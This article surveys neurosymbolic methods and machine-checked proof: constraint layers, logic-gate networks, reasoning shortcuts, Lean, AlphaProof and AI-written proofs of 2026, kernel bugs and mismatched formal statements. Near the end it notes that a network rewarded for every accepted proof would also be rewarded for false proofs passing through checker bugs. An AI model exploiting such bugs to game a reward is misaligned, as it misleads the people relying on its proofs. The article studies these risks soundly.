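The compiled circuit for the 12-by-12 map had a size of about 10¹⁰. In the worst case, circuit size grows exponentially with the size of the rule, but many practical rules contain repeated parts that the compiler can share.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that decides the labels one at a time, in an order the user chooses, instead of calculating probabilities for complete outputs. The layer gives each label the most probable value that the rules still permit. A compilation step before training works out which early choices would leave a later label with no permitted value, so the layer never makes them.

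The order in which the layer decides labels can change the answer. If it decides "cat" first in the example above, it accepts "cat" at 0.7 and then has to accept "animal". If it decides "animal" first, it rejects "animal" at 0.4 and then has to reject "cat". Both outputs are valid, but a semantic probabilistic layer would give the first a probability of 0.48 and the second 0.31.

Konathala and colleagues also tested how much the network itself learns from the constraint. They used *Warcraft* maps of two sizes and counted a route as right if no other route had a lower total weight.

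| | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: right | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CASPER during training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER throughout | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Adding the layer to an already trained network worked almost as well as training with it, and removing it after training eliminated nearly all the benefit. The last layer was therefore enforcing the rules, which the rest of the network had not learned to follow.

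On the larger map, 88% of the routes were valid but not optimal. Semantic probabilistic layers exceeded the time limit of five seconds per training example on both maps. These timeouts don't contradict the 2022 results, because Konathala and colleagues encoded the rule differently, describing a route as a sequence of steps. CASPER's own compilation can also require too much computation, because the amount grows exponentially with the largest number of earlier labels that affect a single later one. If every label has ten possible values, three more such labels multiply the upper bound by 1,000.

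Other constraints concern quantities such as positions on a map. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, handle these by setting the probability to zero in the forbidden region, such as the buildings on a map of pedestrians' movements, and dividing the density by its integral over the remaining region. They use polynomials because a program can integrate them exactly and has to prepare the integral only once for all inputs. Computing the integral is still intractable for some constraints.

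To generate text, *CircuitSynth* (2026) uses a compiled circuit to choose a combination of facts that is guaranteed to obey the rules, and a transformer to put those facts into words. The guarantee doesn't cover the wording, so the transformer could still misstate the facts.

### Networks made of logic gates

A constraint layer restricts only the output. Other researchers have replaced the units inside the network with logical operations. In the logic-gate networks that Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, each unit has two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible truth functions to compute. During training, it outputs a weighted average of smooth versions of all 16. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight.

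This last step can change the result. If a unit gives AND a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4, then for the inputs 1 and 0 it outputs 0.4 during training but 0 afterwards. The finished network always computes a truth function, though not necessarily the right one. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) likewise provides a certificate that every unit in a network of two-input gates is Boolean, but this doesn't guarantee that the network computes the right function for its task.

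Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, use units with any number of inputs. Leaving aside negation and a bias for missing information, their AND unit multiplies together

1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

for all its inputs. A weight of 0 makes the factor 1 and so removes the input, which Kim's soft-AND fails to do. The network learned the exact winning conditions of tic-tac-toe from finished boards, in a form that people can read. Products of many factors are hard to train, however. With 20 inputs of 0.5 and weights of 0.5, the output is only 0.003, and changing any one weight hardly affects it.

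Standard layers can also produce readable formulas, though a formula that describes a network exactly can still be wrong about the problem. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains units with clipped outputs and pushes their weights towards −1, 0 or 1. With suitable biases, each unit then computes a Łukasiewicz AND or OR of its inputs or their negations. On MONK-3, a classic test problem about cartoon robots, one such network produced a formula that accepts a robot if it has neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket, which was right in 97.2% of cases. Leandro describes this as capturing the true rule, but the true rule also accepts any robot that wears a green jacket and holds a sword. The formula wrongly rejects such robots when they have octagonal bodies, which is 12 of the 432 possible robots (2.8%).

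### Logic units inside a language model

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, added logical operations to the feed-forward layers of a language model with 125 million parameters. Two sigmoid units compute values A and B between 0 and 1, and a new unit outputs either A · B, which stands for "A and B", or A · (1 − B), which stands for "A and not B". The new units replaced some of the usual ones, and the total number of parameters stayed the same.

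The model predicted text as well as an ordinary one but did slightly worse on a test of grammar. Only the units in the first layer made informative use of both A and B. Units in deeper layers drifted towards passing on one value and using the other as a soft switch. For example, if B is almost always close to 1, A · B is close to A. A network built with explicit AND units therefore won't necessarily learn to use them as AND.

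In small networks trained to detect whether a row of bits contained an odd number of 1s, a single layer of the new units could handle more bits than larger layers of ordinary units. When a task rewarded this kind of calculation, the logical structure sharpened during training instead of fading.

Oskin then added units that take earlier text into account. One kind estimates whether a feature has occurred before, and another how often. Each has a learned rate of forgetting. With these units, the logical structure spread into deeper layers, and the model regained much of the grammatical performance it had lost. Some of the units were easy to interpret. One type responded to a comparative such as "bigger" and helped to predict "than" a word or two later. But these units made up only a few per cent of the network, and when Oskin replaced all the ordinary units with logical ones, training broke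 down within about 16,000 steps.

### Architectures derived from logical theories

In *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, Nye (2025) proposes deriving the whole network from a logical theory. The method starts with a list of operations, such as AND, OR and NOT, and the laws they obey. It assigns a smooth function to each operation and turns the laws into equations that the weights must satisfy. According to Nye, this makes logical violations "mathematically impossible".

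The functions themselves are familiar. With σ for the sigmoid function, they are

- AND: σ(β(x + y − 1.5))
- OR: σ(β(x + y − 0.5))
- NOT: σ(β(1 − 2x))

These are standard units with weights multiplied by β. They match the truth tables exactly only as β approaches infinity. In Boolean logic, "not (x and y)" equals "(not x) or (not y)". With β = 10 and both inputs true, the left side comes to 0.00005 and the right side to 0.0067. Both round to false, but they aren't equal, so the network violates a law it was built to enforce.

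Raising β reduces the error but makes training harder. For the inputs 1 and 0, the slope of the AND function is about 0.07 when β = 10 and about 10⁻²⁰ when β = 100. Gradient training makes almost no progress when the slope is that small. Nye suggests raising β gradually.

The guarantee also depends on the weights. For example, swapping the inputs to AND leaves the result unchanged only if its two weights are equal. An ordinary training step can make them unequal, so Nye requires a special method that keeps the weights within the permitted set. Riegel and colleagues had already restricted the weights of standard units to guarantee AND.

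Nye also claims that every pass through the network corresponds to a valid derivation. But each pass only evaluates a formula for given truth values, which is one row of a truth table, not a derivation.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Even a perfect constraint layer depends on the network that reads its input. Konathala and colleagues trained networks to add up to 1,024 handwritten digits, using a layer that guarantees the total matches the digits the network read. A network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly will read all 1,024 correctly only 0.6% of the time. In most of the other cases, the total will be wrong even though the layer adds correctly.

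A network can also misread its input systematically and still give the right answers. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. It can arise when the training data labels the final answers but not the intermediate symbols. In one of their examples, the network is trained on only two sums, images of a 4 and a 5 labelled 9 and images of a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings of the four images fit the data, and only one is correct. Adding the example "4 and 2 make 6" would leave six readings, and then adding "2 and 2 make 4" would leave only the correct one.

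More examples don't always help. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two symbols alike, so a network can swap their meanings without changing any decision:

| On the road | What the network reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop |
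| Both | Both | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go |

Every decision is right and every output obeys the rule, so even a complete set of traffic scenes would not reveal the mistake. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one. Rules without symmetry can also allow a shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by always reporting "not P".

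Shortcuts also occur in practice. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested DeepProbLog, a system that passes a neural network's outputs to a logic program. Its F1 score for recognising the intended concepts was 4% on a task with handwritten digits and 25% on one with geometric figures. They then gave the system one labelled example of each concept and had it classify new inputs by their similarity to these examples. The labels provided information that the rules did not contain, and the scores rose to 96% and 94%.

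The car's mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network, but may pass a red light in an emergency as long as it still stops for pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the network outputs a red light instead of a pedestrian, so the new rule allows the ambulance to drive on. An engineer could correctly prove that the ambulance always stops when the network outputs a pedestrian, but the guarantee is only that the output fits the rules, not that it is true.

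## Proofs found by networks and checked by a program

A constraint layer can block outputs that break a rule, but it can't check whether a long argument is valid. A proof assistant can do this if the argument is written in a formal language. It is an ordinary program that checks every step of a proof, whether a person or a neural network wrote it. In 2026, language models settled open problems with proofs that passed such checks. Networks built from standard layers can therefore produce deductions, but the assurance that those deductions are sound comes from the checker.

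### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these proofs are in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. According to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), no other proof assistant has had as wide a following. This is a complete Lean proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
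```

The top line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and". The command "intro h" assumes P ∧ Q and names this assumption h, which leaves Q ∧ P to prove. The last line proves Q from the right half of h, then P from the left half. Commands like these are called tactics. If a network wrote ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ instead, Lean would reject it because it gives a proof of P where a proof of Q is required.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that Lean treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as an item of that type. A proof of P ∧ Q is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of an "if-then" statement is a function that turns any proof of the condition into a proof of the conclusion, so the proof above is a function that swaps the members of a pair. The tactics build this function, and a small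 program called the kernel checks that it has the type the theorem requires.

Only the kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, has to be correct. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". A bad suggestion from a network can waste time, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem unless the kernel has a bug.

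A Lean proof doesn't have to spell out every step. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves the same theorem with the single tactic "grind", which searches for a proof automatically. Some of the deduction in any Lean proof may therefore come from conventional programs.

### AlphaProof

For their system AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with three billion parameters to choose tactics. The transformer reads the current assumptions and goals as text, then suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Lean tries the tactics and rejects those that fail. The rest produce new goals for the transformer to read. A search program explores the resulting tree, focusing on the branches that the transformer rates as promising.

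Each tactic subtracts one point, so a five-step proof scores −5 and shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that need three and five further steps, only the longer part counts, so together they score −5 rather than −8. This encourages the network to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. For reinforcement learning, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed. Even a bad translation was useful, because it was still a precise statement that Lean could check. Kim had suggested adding a proof checker compatible with gradient training,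 but AlphaProof used an ordinary one, since reinforcement learning only needs the checker's response.

For hard problems, the system also generated variants and trained on them. The table gives the share of problems solved. The times are averages, expressed as time on a single chip.

| Computing time per problem | School competitions | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
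|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each proof took two to three days. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. It found no proof for either of the two combinatorics problems, but it didn't present a false one.

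### The proofs of 2026

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a far longer proof, which Claude wrote in Lean two years later, in 11 days. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in 1995. Claude's proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A checker makes a proof this long possible, because without one, even a single fatal error per million lines would leave about 13 in the proof.

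The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 contained new mathematics. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by chance and verified easily, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

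On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. It says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures. It was formalized in Lean the next day. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, also reports a Lean-checked refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had relied on this hypothesis. The time could still grow faster than any polynomial, so the refutation doesn't make 3-SAT easy.

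An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how Lean users rushed to check it with a program he had just created.

### What the network contributed

The network contributes to the reasoning even though the checker discards its mistakes, because the checker can only reject bad proofs, not supply good ones. If there are 1,000 plausible tactics at every step, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 steps. No computer could find a valid one by trying them at random, so the network has to choose well most of the time.

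The local smoothing proof is better evidence on this point than AlphaProof's results. AlphaProof received Lean's response after every tactic and also relied on a search program, while OpenAI's model had an argument on October 18, a day before the Lean version.

These proofs refute the claim that networks built from inner products and activation functions cannot deduce. Kim's narrower complaint, that nothing in the layers guarantees sound deduction, is still correct, because the same weights that produce valid proofs also produce failed attempts.

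### Proofs written in prose

More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code. OpenAI warned in the release notes, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". One day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

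Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this isn't the error rate of the collection:

- Readers had had only one day to look for mistakes, and nobody could have read all the manuscripts closely in that time.
- OpenAI withdrew papers it couldn't repair. Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they regard as normal in research mathematics.
- The three withdrawals came from a single error, so they are not three independent failures.
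- The 722 manuscripts include those with Lean code, where a fatal mistake is much less likely to survive.

The true rate could be much higher than 0.4%. To estimate it, experts would have to check a random sample of the prose proofs in full. Even if they found no fatal errors in 100 papers, the true rate could still be almost 3%. The withdrawals are also weak evidence that Lean code prevents errors, because a single error placed at random would have had about a 55% chance of being in a paper without code.

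Proofs written in prose are slow to check, even for a few problems. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted proofs for ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

Adding a Lean proof doesn't necessarily confirm the prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that

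x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

The original proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. It factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without noting the error, and Lean accepted the result.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m by derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5. The Lean code proves the main result in a slightly different way and doesn't confirm the paper's lemma, though Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the lemma is false.

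They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do. This limits methods that must work for every text, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one paper with its Lean version.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 it accepted a false proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the problem to a missing check on some definitions. Without that check, it was possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. The developers released a fix an hour after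 receiving the report.

An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because the week-old version that Kumar used had a different bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them.

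Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. As de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. Although this looks circular, a false theorem would now have to get past both programs.

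Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Such bugs still matter for training, because a network rewarded for every proof Lean accepts would also be rewarded for a false proof that got through because of a bug.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

A perfect kernel would confirm only that the proof matches the formal statement. The Xena Project gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

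```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the whole numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass.

Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. Suppose someone corrects the example by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but also adds the condition a + b + c < 3 by mistake. Three positive whole numbers add up to at least 3, so no numbers meet the conditions and the theorem is trivially true. The kernel would accept a short proof, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would think the proof had settled Fermat's problem.

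A reader can spot such a slip in one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. This reasoning works when an error would make the theorem false, but not when it would make the theorem weaker.

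The Xena Project counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything.

*The Footprint Moved* describes a similar problem in the website Artificial Wasteland's review of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Reviewers also have to check that a proof doesn't rest on an added assumption, since an author can declare the desired theorem to be an axiom. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore include a check that a proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

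### Machine-checked software

The same gap exists when the theorem is about a program. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published Claude's proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

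According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. They show that each one finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

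The proofs don't show that the libraries produce correct results. An image reader that turned every picture upside down without crashing could pass the same check. The theorems also describe a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they apply to a real machine only as far as the model matches it. They don't cover functions that the 239 test programs never call.

### Reasoning without a formal statement

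Lean can confirm that "the pump is off" follows from "if the pump is running, the warning lamp is lit" and "the lamp is not lit", but it can't check whether the rule about the lamp is true. If the bulb has burned out, the rule is false and the pump may be running.

Much everyday reasoning also reaches conclusions that its premises don't guarantee. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms picks the most likely explanation, and a judge may have to decide whether a driver took "reasonable care". People could write the probabilities or a definition of "reasonable" into a formal system, and Lean could then check what follows from them. Choosing those premises would still take judgement, and a language model that chose them badly could reach a wrong diagnosis through a valid proof.
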